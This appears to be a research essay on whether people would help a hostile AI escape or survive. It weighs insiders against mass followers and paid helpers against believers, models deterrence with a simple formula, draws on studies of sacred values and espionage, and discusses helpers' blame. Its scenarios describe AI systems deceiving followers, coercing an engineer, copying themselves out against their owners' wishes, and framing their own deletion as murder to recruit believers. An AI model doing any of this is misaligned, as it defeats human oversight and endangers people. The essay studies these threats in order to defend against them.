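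*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, imagines an AI system that can plan and persuade very well but can run only in a handful of large data centers. Any open grab for power might get it switched off, so it first builds a religious movement. It tells devotees that it is divine, more skeptical people that the religion is a useful metaphor for a prosperous partnership, and the most calculating that it is going to win anyway and they might as well join. Only the devotees fit the usual picture of a cult. The calculating followers are closer to paid helpers, since they join for what they will get.

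These stories differ mainly in how long an AI system would stay clever enough to plan against humans but too weak to act without them. Believers hardly matter if that period lasts a week but could matter a great deal if it lasts ten years, and none of the stories is evidence about how long it will last.

### A few insiders or a large following?

An administrator with the right password could do more to help an AI system copy itself than a million admirers without one. In an interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun gives a broader reason to pay attention to insiders. She argues that so few people can build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs can shape decisions affecting everyone. One influential person told her he worried, "what if the monkeys are still running the show?", by which he meant humans. Sun doesn't think this view is common in AI companies, but she worries that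 people like him make it harder to agree on safety policy, which is a harm they can do lawfully.

More capable AI could make each insider more valuable. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, an essay about a powerful Anthropic model, argues that the model reduces the "minimum viable coalition", the smallest group of people who could cause a targeted disruption. The essay is about people using AI to seize power, but the same reasoning applies to an AI system that relies on human helpers. If the system can do the technical work itself, it may need only one person to give it access.

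Requiring two people to approve any sensitive action is a simple precaution that makes this harder. The high estimate in the previous section was ten committed helpers among about 10,000 developers with useful access, or one in 1,000. If the two approvers are chosen at random, the chance that both are committed helpers is about one in a million. The real chance would be higher, because colleagues who share unusual beliefs often work together, and an AI system might be able to influence who got the request. One of the two might also approve it carelessly. Even so, the requirement removes much of the advantage of having a single committed helper.

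*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* gives another reason to doubt that insiders are enough. An AI system that tried to win over the people who run it might split the company unless it persuaded all the important ones at nearly the same time. Even if it succeeded and they released it, they couldn't easily stop legislators, the public or a foreign government from forcing a shutdown.

A large following might protect an AI system by making it politically difficult to shut down. But people don't need to believe in an AI system to protect it. Customers and investors who would lose money are a much bigger obstacle to a shutdown than worshippers are. The essay's rough scores for present conditions, which are the writer's guesses, are 8 out of 10 for how unthinkable it would be to shut down or severely restrict AI in its current form, and only 2 for the protection that any movement around AI provides.

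A few insiders matter more than a mass following for helping an AI system escape, but probably not for helping it survive afterward. Insiders are most useful before anyone knows there is a problem. Once everyone knows, they lose their access, and the system needs people who can vote, protest, or refuse to cooperate with its removal. Public sympathy for a system could also persuade an insider that letting it out is right.

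### Why an AI system might not want believers

Hiring people is already easy. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks of opening, according to Mehta and Deshkumar, and the 303 listings they studied drew 50,953 applications. Some of those listings sought help with fraud or impersonation. An AI system with money could choose among thousands of applicants without persuading any of them that machines should replace humans.

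The marketplace may be less useful than these numbers suggest. Only 37 of the listings were marked as completed, and 35 of those showed no places filled. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 listings, with one false alarm, so a platform could catch the crudest abuses if it wanted to. It would be much harder to notice when several harmless-looking tasks add up to something dangerous, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) says filters will have to do this. The same review warns against generalizing from this one early study. Still, RentAHuman had plenty of willing people and too little genuine work for them.

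An AI system may also come to need fewer people of any kind. RentAHuman's description, published by Y Combinator, lists jobs that AI agents still can't do, including picking up supplies and taking photographs in shops. Better robots would shorten that list. An AI system could also have less need for a human name on documents. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recalls a 1986 book in which the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen argued that a company doesn't legally need any humans inside it. He imagined one that replaced its workers with machines, let computers make its decisions and bought back its own stock. *AI-enabled coups* argues that human dictators could replace even their loyal supporters with AI systems. A hostile AI system would have at least as much reason to replace its human supporters.

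A movement's openness is a further drawback. A church or a campaign attracts journalists, critics and informers, and it gives investigators a place to start. If one member commits a violent crime, the authorities may look closely at the AI system too. A system that was hiding successfully would therefore have good reason to discourage such a movement.

These are good arguments, and they probably hold for the early stages of most plans. They are weaker in four situations.

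The first is a long period in which AI systems can plan and persuade but still depend on people to build, repair and power their computers. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* requires such a period, and also requires that only one or a few systems be this capable. If many developers had such systems, some system would probably try a faster route before any movement had time to grow. The essay rates the present situation only 2 out of 10 on this condition.

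Second, some jobs can't be disguised. An engineer with access to a model's weights will usually understand what it means to copy them to an outsider, so the AI system would need someone willing to do it. Money or threats might be enough, but an engineer with a high salary is expensive to bribe, and one under threat can go to the company's security team.

An AI system might also need public consent, for example to keep running legally or to gain rights. Paid campaigners can help, but voters and judges may discount them after learning who is paying. Sincere supporters are more persuasive because they aren't being paid.

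Believers would matter most once the public knew that an AI system was hostile. Banks could then freeze its accounts, marketplaces could block its listings, and strangers would be suspicious of odd jobs. The system would have trouble paying or deceiving anyone, so it would have to rely on threats, on criminals who accepted whatever money it had left, and on people who still thought it was right. Many believers would probably leave at the same moment, as most of Aum Shinrikyo's did. Those who stayed could be very useful to it, but they would be far fewer than the people who had been willing to rent it a server.

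## Are committed helpers harder to deter than paid ones?

Committed helpers are probably harder to deter with threats of punishment than paid ones, but most of them should be easier to deter by making a plan unlikely to work. Someone who wants an AI system to win has little reason to risk prison for a plan that will fail, whereas a contractor who has already been paid may not care whether it works. The exception is a believer who sees helping as a duty, whatever the result. Psychologists have found people who seem to reason this way about land, religion and nation, but not yet about AI.

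### A model of the choice

Suppose a person will help an AI system if

qV + R > pF

- q is the chance that the plan succeeds.
- V is the value the person places on success.
- R is the reward for acting, such as a fee.
- p is the chance of punishment.
- F is what the punishment would cost the person.

V, R and F must be in the same units, such as thousands of dollars. The two probabilities are the person's own estimates, so a defense deters only people who know about it. Deterrence by punishment means raising p or F, and deterrence by denial means lowering q.

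Suppose a contractor has no interest in the AI system's success, expects a fee of 50 and would lose 1,000 if punished. Any chance of punishment above 5% would deter the contractor, because the expected loss would be greater than the fee. Now suppose a believer faces the same punishment and wants no fee, but values success at 5,000 and thinks the plan has a 50% chance of working. The expected benefit is 2,500, so even certain punishment would not deter the believer. But if the chance of punishment is 50%, the expected loss is 500, and the believer will give up once the chance of success falls below 10%.

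Some people may also value doing their duty for its own sake. This adds a term, D, to the left-hand side. If D is 1,500, the person will act even when both failure and punishment are certain.

| | Punishment alone | Denial, when p is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor (R = 50) | Works once p exceeds 5% | Not needed |
| Believer who wants a result (V = 5,000, q = 50%) | Fails even if p is 100% | Works once q falls below 10% |
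| Believer with a duty (D = 1,500) | Fails even if p is 100% | Fails even if q is zero |

Strong defenses won't discourage a believer who feels a duty to help the AI, but they can still stop that person, because someone who can't get a password can't hand it over.

These numbers are all invented, and the comparison depends on the size of the fee. A contractor who received 2,500 in advance would be as hard to deter by punishment as the believer who wants a result, and lowering the chance of success would make no difference to the contractor. A rich AI system could therefore get from paid helpers some of the determination that believers offer for free.

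Catching people early can deter believers even when later punishment would not. If an arrest also stops the plan, the chance of success falls to (1 − p)q. A conviction two years after the AI system has escaped does not lower that chance. With early arrests, the believer who wants a result acts only if 2,500(1 − p) is more than 1,000p, so a chance of arrest above about 71% is enough to deter them.

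For someone who wants results, q should be the amount by which their own help raises the chance of success. One of a million supporters adds almost nothing, but an engineer who alone holds the password could determine whether the effort succeeds. Requiring a second person's approval makes the act harder and also lowers that engineer's q.

Commitment affects deterrence mainly when the risk is serious, and it may not matter for small favors. If Marta the dispatcher and a contractor each think that renting a server carries a 1% chance of punishment, the expected penalty is only 10, and both will do it.

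### When money makes people angrier

People with sacred values refuse to trade them for money or other material gain, so they are an exception to the model's assumption that enough money could outweigh anything a person values. In *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested how such people respond to a bargain by surveying 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

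All the participants opposed the compromises they read about, but only some ruled them out however great the benefit to their people. Ginges and colleagues call this group moral absolutists. It included 54% of the students, roughly four in five refugees and the 46% of settlers who would never give up any of the "Land of Israel".

Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, all the students read about a two-state deal in which Palestinians would give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem. A third read nothing more. Another third read that Israel would also pay each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for ten years. The rest read that Israel would formally declare that it was giving up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank.

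The payment made the deal more acceptable to students who were not absolutists, but it made absolutists angrier, more disgusted and more supportive of violent opposition. Settlers showed the same pattern when the deal included $1 billion a year from the United States to Israel for 100 years, and even when the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect. They cut the odds of intense anger and disgust among students by almost half, and the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters. Among refugees, the odds of feeling joy at news of a suicide attack also fell by almost half. The concessions did not make people noticeably more confident that the deal would bring peace, so they probably worked by showing that the other side was giving up something sacred too.

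These experiments measured reactions to hypothetical deals, not actual behavior. They also tested offers rather than threats, so they don't show that punishment backfires. Some evidence suggests it can. Atran (2025) reports in *What Sustains Wars* that sanctions against Iran's nuclear program increased support for it among some Iranians, mostly rural, religious supporters of the government.

In *The price of your soul*, participants could sell their stated choices for real money, up to $100 each, by signing a document that committed them to nothing. Most people sold some choices and refused to sell others. Few asking prices were close to the limit, which suggests that a higher limit would have changed little, although someone who turns down $100 might accept $1 million.

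People may still give up one moral value for another. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* examined judgments about sacrificing civilians in a war, varying how many soldiers each civilian's death would save. It concludes that people balance conflicting values. Ginges and colleagues also accept that people can weigh sacred values against each other. A believer who could not be bought might therefore respond to a reminder that the AI system's plan would kill someone.

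If these results apply to AI, offering believers a reward to report an AI system could make some of them more determined. A developer might do better with a symbolic concession, such as acknowledging that the system's interests may matter or promising not to delete it. This is a guess, and a promise the developer could not safely keep might cause more anger later.

### Do believers care whether a plan will work?

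Ginges and Atran (2011), in *War as a moral imperative (not just practical politics by other means)*, tested something close to this question. In anonymous questionnaires, 656 settlers reported whether they had taken part in various illegal acts and whether they would do so if a peace agreement dismantled their settlement. They also rated how effective and how righteous each kind of act was.

| | Variation explained by effectiveness | Variation explained by righteousness |
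|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use violence | Less than 0.01% | 11.6% |
| Willingness to break the law without violence | 3.0% | 9.6% |

Settlers who thought violence worked were no more willing to use it than those who thought it didn't. But beliefs about effectiveness helped predict whether they would block roads, occupy land illegally or disobey orders. Renting a server for an AI system is more like blocking a road than attacking someone, so persuading helpers that their efforts will fail may deter nonviolent ones more than violent ones. However, beliefs about effectiveness explain only a small percentage of the variation, and even the belief that an action is righteous leaves most of it unexplained.

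In a related experiment, 50 American students read that a hostile country had captured 100 hostages. Those considering diplomacy wanted it to save 58 hostages, on average, before they would support it, while those considering military action wanted it to save only 12. People in Nigeria gave similar answers, 62 for diplomacy and 27 for military action. Success seems to matter less to people when they consider war, though approving of a government's attack is much easier than taking part in one.

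Ginges and Atran suggest why people might reason this way. Everyone on the winning side benefits from a victory, so a selfish person would let others do the fighting. Groups whose members felt obliged to fight would tend to defeat selfish groups, and other groups might copy their customs. An AI movement would have to create for itself the loyalty and sense of obligation that nations and religions have built up over generations.

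### Devoted actors

Researchers call people with this kind of loyalty devoted actors. CRIC (2017), a conflict research center at Oxford, describes them as "duty-based" agents who protect cherished values with little regard for likely risks or rewards. The theory combines sacred values with identity fusion, the feeling of being inseparable from a group. According to the theory, each makes people more willing to sacrifice themselves, and the two together have an additional effect.

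Much of the evidence comes from the war against the Islamic State (ISIS). For *The devoted actor's will to fight* (2017), Gómez and Atran interviewed 56 Kurdish and Arab fighters in Iraq after a battle in which about 90 ISIS fighters faced several hundred opponents and lost more than half their number. When asked to choose between their most important values and the groups closest to them, 59% of the men interviewed put at least one value ahead of their family. These men were also more willing to make major sacrifices. In Spain, where nobody in the sample was at war, more than 77% chose their family.

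The fighters cared more about a side's "spiritual" strength (its conviction and courage) than about its weapons and numbers. Gómez and Atran take this as evidence that such people do not act by weighing gains against losses. But a fighter who thinks conviction wins battles may simply have a high estimate of q. Some of the Spanish results support this interpretation, because people who saw ISIS as spiritually strong were less willing to make sacrifices for democracy. A formidable opponent seems to have discouraged them, as the basic model predicts.

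Devoted actors, as researchers measure them, are fairly common. According to Atran, they made up about a third of residents sampled in two Moroccan neighborhoods with a history of jihadist recruitment, a fifth of people surveyed in Gaza in 2025, and 49% of a group of Taiwanese reservists, emergency workers and others likely to respond to an invasion. But most people with extreme beliefs never act on them, so someone who scores as a devoted actor might still be deterred.

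Later research has not always found that combining fusion with sacred values has an extra effect. *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* reported support for the theory among 260 Moroccans and 644 Spaniards. But Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021), in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, did not find the effect in six studies of attitudes to gun control and abortion. Fusion with the cause was consistently the best predictor of whether people said they would fight or die for it. Sacred values mattered in five of the six studies when considered alone, but added less once fusion was taken into account.

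Gómez worked on both projects, so this was not a dispute between rival camps. Danger may explain the difference. In Gómez and Atran's Spanish sample, the combined effect appeared when participants had been reminded of the 2004 Madrid train bombings, whereas Martel and colleagues did not remind anyone of an attack on their group. Martel and colleagues' results cast doubt on the theory's account of how devotion works. These results are not evidence against the finding that money can backfire, because the team did not repeat the 2007 experiments.

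For AI, fusion may be more worrying than belief. Someone who has spent months confiding in a chatbot might feel that an attack on it is an attack on themselves, whether or not they believe in AI succession. A person can hold that belief for years without feeling this way about any AI system.

### Why Americans have spied

Espionage is a more practical way to compare paid and committed helpers, because spies often use access that an employer gave them. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), written for the US Defense Department research center PERSEREC, examines 209 people. The table counts each person once, by their only or main motive.

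| Began spying | Money | Divided loyalties | Disgruntlement | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 30 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 68 |
| 1980–1989 | 47 | 13 | 5 | 9 | 74 |
| 1990–2015 | 25 | 24 | 10 | 8 | 67 |
| All | 102 | 52 | 27 | 28 | 209 |

About half of the 209 spies acted mainly for money and a quarter from "divided loyalties", which means putting another country or cause ahead of the United States. That category therefore includes attachment to a homeland as well as ideology. Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980.

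Money as a motive fell from 63% of espionage cases in the 1980s to 37% after 1990, while divided loyalties rose from 18% to 36%. The change looked even larger in an earlier PERSEREC count, reported by the Washington Times in 2008, in which loyalty or ideology was the main motive for 17 of the 37 known spies since 1990 and money for only ten. Herbig warned at the time that the 11 cases since 2000 were too few to reveal a trend, and loyalty and ideology lost their lead over money as more cases were added.

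The increase may not mean that Americans have become more ideological. PERSEREC links it to a larger share of naturalized citizens with ties abroad. Herbig also counted more kinds of offense than before, including leaks and illegal exports. Over a longer period, the trend went the other way. *Treason 101*, a US government guide, describes ideology as a motive that "diminished sharply after the 1940s."

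These figures can't show which kind of spy is harder to deter, because they leave out people who considered spying and decided against it, and nobody knows how many there were. If 10,000 people had been tempted by money and 100 by loyalty, about 1% of the first group and 52% of the second would have gone ahead. If 200 had been tempted by money and 10,000 by loyalty, those tempted by loyalty would have been much easier to deter.

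Unpaid spies aren't always believers. Of the 94 who received no money, the authorities caught 46 before they could pass on any information, and only 24 acted from ideology or divided loyalties without seeking payment.

It is also unknown whether believers are easier to catch than paid spies. Herbig lists detection methods by period but not by motive, and the authorities often conceal how they caught someone. Since 1990, surveillance and tips have been the most common known methods, together making up more than half of the total. Both could expose a believer as easily as a paid spy.

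Individual cases suggest that the threat of prison may not stop a committed spy, but losing a handler might. Kendall and Gwendolyn Myers passed information to Cuba for three decades without pay, out of sympathy with its revolution. Ben-Ami Kadish, an engineer at a US Army arsenal, gave Israel classified documents from 1979 to 1985, also without pay. He stopped when the FBI arrested Jonathan Pollard, another of his handler's sources, and the handler fled to Israel. Kadish may have been frightened, but he had also lost the person who collected the documents. When the FBI questioned him in 2008, he lied at first because his old handler told him to.

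Tai Shen Kuo, who spied for China mainly for money, cooperated with prosecutors against one of his own sources, which helped reduce his sentence from more than 15 years to five. Another source, the Pentagon analyst Gregg Bergersen, said on a hidden FBI recording that he was worried he would go to jail if anyone found out, but he still let Kuo copy a classified report for cash. Paid helpers can therefore also ignore a serious threat if they think nobody is watching.

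Kadish later told the judge that he had thought he was helping Israel "without harming the United States." Someone protecting an AI system from deletion might feel the same way. Explaining the harm could deter that person more effectively than a longer prison sentence.

### How commitment weakens

People can stop acting on their beliefs without giving them up. Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, note that former violent extremists rarely abandon their views and more often lose the motivation to defend them. Researchers call this disengagement, as opposed to deradicalization, which means a change of belief.

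Hamid and colleagues studied 30 men in Barcelona who supported Lashkar-e-Taiba, the Pakistani group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. In a brain scanner, the men rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to fight and die for various values. They averaged 6.6 for sacred values and 3.8 for others. Brain areas associated with weighing costs were less active when the men considered sacred values. This fits the idea that people treat such values as duties, though the same areas have other functions.

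The researchers then showed the men invented answers, which they presented as the average from Barcelona's Pakistani community. Some were two points lower than the participant's own. Afterward, the men's willingness to fight fell about as much for sacred values as for others. Some men were also outraged by the answers. The values seem to have remained sacred, at least for the 18 men the researchers could reach six months later. The experiment had no comparison group and measured only stated willingness, but it suggests that their own community may influence people who won't respond to money.

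Fellow believers might be able to dissuade some of an AI system's sympathizers. For example, Faggella could say publicly that the system was unworthy, or a respected campaigner for AI welfare could say that helping it escape would hurt the cause. A government official or a rival developer's safety team would probably have less influence. Atran reports that far-right partisans in the United States and Europe disregarded fact-checks on subjects they held sacred.

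An AI system could also lose its followers by betraying their beliefs. One ISIS fighter told Atran's team that he would no longer trust his comrades if they compromised on Islamic law. The most devoted participants, when asked to imagine that their group had given up a sacred value, chose the value over the group. Evidence of an AI system's real goals could therefore deter followers better than a threat, because it would reduce V.

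But people who leave one group may help the next. Many Sunni Arabs in Iraqi camps had come to see ISIS as brutal, corrupt and hypocritical, yet still wanted the kind of state it had promised. A disappointed successionist could likewise conclude that the right AI had not arrived yet.

Punishment doesn't reliably weaken belief. In a study of 35 Spanish prisons that Atran describes, jihadists were still as attached to their group and religion after an average of nearly five years, while members of violent gangs had become less attached to theirs. The threat of prison had already failed to deter these jihadists, so they may be unusually committed. Even strong attachments can fade outside prison, as the title of *Shared dysphoric experiences activate identity fusion, but not forever* indicates. Most of the Unification Church recruits Barker followed eventually left, as did most of Aum Shinrikyo's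 members.

Clumsy attempts at deterrence could make sympathizers more committed. In *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, people who experienced social exclusion became more willing to fight for values they had not previously held sacred. A company that ostracized employees for taking AI welfare seriously might make them willing to fight for what had been only an opinion. Many believers are open about their views, so a company usually has time to talk to them instead.

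### Which believers would be hardest to deter?

Careful successionists should be among the easier believers to deter, since they want a particular future and would gain nothing from an AI's failed escape. Accelerationists who think the universe rewards whatever spreads fastest would have even less reason to help an AI that was losing.

Marta is harder to classify. Her belief that AI minds should outlast human ones suggests she wants a particular outcome. If she learned that the company would find and delete any copy within an hour, she might not bother to help. But if she thought abandoning the agent would be like leaving someone to drown, she might help anyway, and the company would have to rely on stopping her rather than deterring her.

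Believers are most likely to be harder to deter if they are like this second Marta, or if they worship a god they think has given them an order. Such people may be rare, but an AI system could try to create more of them by describing its deletion as a murder that only they can prevent. Friends in a wider movement might still talk some of them out of helping, but someone who trusts only the chatbot has no such friends, and a misaligned chatbot would have no reason to discourage them.

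## Is a sincere believer more to blame than a deceived or coerced helper?

A sincere believer is usually more to blame, because they know what they are doing, mean to do it and could easily refuse. A deceived helper lacks that knowledge, and a coerced helper may have no acceptable way to refuse. Comparing the believer with someone who helps for money is much harder, because philosophers disagree about whether a sincere moral mistake is any excuse.

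### Five people who might have rented the server

Suppose the freight company's agent gets its server, and the copy locks the company's engineers out of their network for two days. A shipment of medicine never reaches a hospital, and a patient dies. Any of five people might have rented the server.

| Helper | What they knew | What they wanted | What choice they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived freelancer | That a client wanted hosting for a website | The fee | Could refuse, but had no reason to |
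| Threatened engineer | That the agent would attack the network and people could get hurt | To stop the agent from publishing private messages | Could refuse, at a price |
| Paid contractor | The same as the engineer | The fee | Could refuse |
| Marta, a successionist | The same as the engineer | A future that belongs to AI minds | Could refuse |
| Hopeful believer | That the agent was defying its owners, but not that anyone could get hurt | A better life for everyone | Could refuse |

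The philosopher Brink distinguishes a justification, which means that an act was not wrong, from an excuse, which means that the person was not to blame for a wrong act. Helping the agent was wrong in all five cases, so blame depends on whether the helper has an excuse.

A freelancer who helps a runaway AI system because they believe it is a small firm has a good excuse. Harman (2011), in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?*, describes Anne, who spoons cyanide into Bill's coffee believing it is sugar. If Anne isn't to blame for the mistake, she isn't to blame for the poisoning. Alice, who thinks the powder is equally likely to be sugar or cyanide and serves it anyway, is to blame even though she doesn't know which it is. A freelancer who thought there was an even chance that the client was a runaway AI system, and did the work anyway, would be to blame for the same reason.

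The freelancer doesn't have to investigate every client, though. In *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, Rosen (1999) imagines a walker, Ed, who strays onto private land. Ed could have checked the boundaries at the municipal office, but ordinary prudence only requires him to watch for signs. For a freelancer, a sign might be an offer of triple the usual fee and a request for secrecy.

The engineer's excuse depends on the threat. Arpaly points out in *On Being “Blameless Among One’s Contemporaries”* that very few people care enough about morality to die rather than commit a crime. Someone who gives in to a death threat therefore shows no less concern for others than most people would. But most people would expect an engineer to put up with embarrassment when strangers' lives are at risk. English law is stricter still, accepting duress as a defense only when the threat is of death or serious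 injury, and never for murder.

Marta has neither excuse, because she knew the relevant facts and acted freely, though she didn't know she was doing wrong. She may not have wanted anyone to die, but she accepted that risk on behalf of people who had no say in it.

The hopeful believer made a mistake about the facts, which puts them closer to the freelancer. For Arpaly, such a mistake excuses someone only if the belief passes two tests. It must be one that would have justified the act if it were true, and it must be honest, meaning that the person would still have held it if they had cared about the right things. The hopeful believer probably fails the first test, because even a kind AI system's supporters have no obvious right to free it in secret from the people responsible for it. Whether they pass the second depends on where the hope came from. Arpaly describes Solomon, who grows up in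 a remote farming community and honestly believes that women are worse than men at abstract thought. If he moves to a university, meets brilliant women and still believes it, the belief has become prejudice. Similarly, someone who still believes the agent is kind after reading logs in which it plans an attack is no longer making an honest mistake.

### Does it help to think you are right?

Rosen thinks that Marta's ignorance of right and wrong could excuse her. The argument, a version of which appears in Rosen's *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), goes roughly like this:

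1. People who act from ignorance are to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. They are to blame for being ignorant only if they neglected a duty, such as asking questions or stopping to think.
3. This is as true of ignorance about right and wrong as it is of ignorance about facts.
4. Some people take reasonable care over their moral beliefs and still get them wrong.
5. Therefore, those people are not to blame when they act on their mistakes.

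Rosen's main example is a lord in ancient Sumer who buys and sells slaves. Everyone the lord knows accepts slavery, and only a moral genius would see what was wrong with it. Rosen thinks slavery was just as wrong then, but he thinks it makes more sense to regret the state of the world than to be angry with the lord.

Unlike the Sumerian lord, Marta has had many chances to hear the other side, since hardly anyone around her thinks people should help machines take over. Arpaly observes that most Nazis went to church as children and became Nazis as teenagers or adults, often while arguing with people who disagreed. Successionists also usually come to their view as adults. If Marta ignored objections because she didn't want to hear them, even Rosen could blame her. But if she considered them all carefully and was still convinced, she would be blameless under Rosen's argument.

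Harman rejects the third step. Her example is a man who kills an abortion doctor because he believes it will prevent abortions. If he has thought about it for years and listened to his critics, he is blameless on Rosen's argument, which Harman finds deeply implausible. She proposes that people have a duty to believe the moral truths relevant to what they do, and that failing in this duty often shows too little concern for the people affected. She thinks a slaveholder is to blame because he knows he is enslaving someone, whether or not he knows that this is wrong. On Harman's view, Marta is to blame because she knew that people could get hurt, whereas Anne knew nothing that should have stopped her from serving the coffee.

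The drawback of this view is that people can be to blame for a belief they formed responsibly, which Harman accepts and calls a kind of moral bad luck. William FitzPatrick takes a position between hers and Rosen's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*. He holds people responsible for moral ignorance that comes from faults such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity, even if they don't see these as faults. Marta decided that AI minds deserve to outlast human ones without ever asking which AI minds, so FitzPatrick could blame her for incuriosity. Neil Levy objects that it isn't reasonable to expect people to correct faults they don't recognize, because from their own point of view they have no reason to.

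Arpaly defends Harman's conclusion with an argument about praise. Honest ignorance of the facts takes away credit as well as blame. Someone who gives a sick man vitamins, thinking they are poison, deserves no credit when he recovers. If moral ignorance worked the same way, Huckleberry Finn would deserve no credit for helping Jim escape from slavery, because Huck believes he is doing wrong. But most readers admire him, since he responds to Jim as a fellow human being. Arpaly concludes that moral ignorance doesn't take away credit, and so doesn't take away blame. But Michael Zimmerman, whose view is close to Rosen's, thinks Huck is to blame.

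In the 13th century, Thomas Aquinas considered in *Summa Theologiae* whether people must obey a mistaken conscience and whether obeying it excuses them. He answered that people who disobey it do wrong, because they are choosing what they believe to be bad. Whether obeying it excuses them, he wrote, depends on the mistake. A man who sleeps with another man's wife because he believes he is obliged to has no excuse, since he ought to know God's law. A man who sincerely mistakes her for his own wife does have one, as long as he wasn't careless. Aquinas also cited Jesus's warning that people would kill the apostles in the sincere belief that they were serving God, a belief that did not make the killing any less bad.

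If Marta's conscience mistakenly tells her to help the agent, Aquinas holds that she does wrong whether she helps or refuses. He doesn't think she is trapped, because she can give up the mistaken belief. This advice is demanding but sensible, since to follow it she must examine her belief before acting on it. In *You Should Have Known*, Ogle (2022) uses Aquinas's account of negligence to argue that people can sometimes be accountable for sins they are completely unaware of. Ogle also warns that such judgments breed resentment and mistrust when they go too far.

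Rosen's argument is strongest when a whole society shares the mistake. That is rarely true of people who would help an AI system against other humans, because nearly everyone they know would tell them not to. Most committed helpers would therefore be at least partly to blame on any of these views.

### Conviction or money?

The paid contractor knew that helping was wrong and did it for the fee. If sincere moral ignorance is an excuse, the contractor can't use it and is more to blame than a careful believer.

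Rosen's argument may also excuse some contractors. In another of his examples, a woman named Bonnie shoves aside a parent who has been waiting in the rain with two small children, and takes their taxi. She admits they had a right to it, but she doesn't care. Rosen suggests that she is also ignorant, because she doesn't know how much other people matter. By this reasoning, a contractor who didn't care about the danger might be as blameless as Marta, and the person most clearly to blame would be one who felt bad about taking the money and took it anyway. It seems odd to blame a person with a troubled conscience more than one with no conscience, which is a reason to doubt Rosen's argument.

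Harman and Arpaly would compare how much each helper cared about the people who could get hurt. The contractor risked strangers' lives for money, which shows very little concern. Marta may have cared more, for example if she tried to make sure that hospital deliveries got through. If the agent can suffer, wanting to protect it is also a decent motive, and her mistake would be letting it outweigh other people's lives. But a successionist who thinks human deaths don't matter cares no more about the victims than the contractor does, and one who hopes for those deaths is worse.

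Sacrifice shows how strong a conviction is, but not whether it is right. Suicide bombers sacrifice more than almost anyone. People sometimes admire believers for what they give up, and Marta paid for the server herself and risked prison, while the contractor made a profit. Why the contractor wanted the money also matters, since someone paying for a child's operation is easier to forgive than someone buying a boat.

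Sincerity itself makes little difference to how much a believer is to blame. A believer who tried hard not to hurt anyone is probably less to blame than a contractor who took the same risk for money, but one who welcomed the deaths is more to blame than a contractor who merely ignored the danger.

### When the AI did the persuading

Suppose Marta had no interest in AI minds until the agent spent six months persuading her that they should replace human ones. She would still be a committed helper, but the agent would have partly caused her belief.

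The nearest parallel is the rest of Bonnie's story. She used to care about others, until a virus rewired the part of her brain responsible for that concern. She is healthy again, reasons well, and has considered the arguments for morality from Plato to Kant, but finds them all unconvincing. Rosen concludes that she is not to blame, since she did nothing wrong to become like this and has reflected on her new values more than most people reflect on theirs.

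A conversation differs from a virus because Marta could have ended it, talked to a friend or read a critic. If she knew that the agent needed a server, she also knew that it would benefit from converting her, which was a reason to be suspicious. Rosen's own test, whether she neglected a duty to inquire, would then count against her. She would have a better case if the agent had hidden what it wanted until she was already convinced.

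In *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, Wolf (1987) describes someone with even less control over his values: JoJo, the favorite son of a sadistic dictator. He grows up admiring his father, and as an adult he has people tortured on a whim. He acts as he wants to and is happy to be that kind of person. Wolf doubts that he is responsible, because anyone with his childhood might have turned out the same, and he can't tell right from wrong. She calls this inability a lack of sanity, and thinks it partly applies to Nazis and slaveholders too.

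Ordinary people seem to judge JoJo more harshly. In *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2010) gave each of three versions of the story to a different group of thirty students and asked how blameworthy he was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

| Version of the story | Average blame |
|---|---|
| Nothing about his childhood | 5.8 |
| Raised by the dictator, cut off from the outside world | 4.77 |
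| The same, but at 21 he spends a year in a country whose leaders respect their people | 4.93 |

JoJo's upbringing reduced the blame by about a point, but none of the students who read about it thought he was blameless. His year abroad made no significant difference, although a larger study might have found one. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people blame someone less when the truth is harder for that person to see. If so, people might make some allowance for six months of skilled persuasion. Marta, though, had an ordinary childhood and was free to listen to other people, so the truth should have been easier for her to see than for JoJo. On Wolf's view, her blame depends mainly on whether she could still recognize that she was wrong. Most people who joined the Unification Church later left of their own accord, which suggests that intense persuasion doesn't usually destroy this ability.

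Marta would have a much better excuse if the agent had lied to her about facts, for example by inventing evidence that the company was torturing thousands of conscious copies. Harman allows that a moral mistake based on a blameless factual mistake need not show any lack of concern for others. Aquinas would ask whether Marta had been careless in believing the agent. To the extent that its lies were convincing, she would be a deceived helper as well as a committed one.

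Mental illness can also be an excuse. Arpaly imagines a woman with schizophrenia who attacks her professor because she believes he is the devil. Caring more about morality would not have prevented the delusion, so the attack doesn't show that she cares too little. Some chatbot users may be in a similar position. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic*, reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who killed herself. If a chatbot drew someone that ill into helping it against other people, that person might bear almost no blame.

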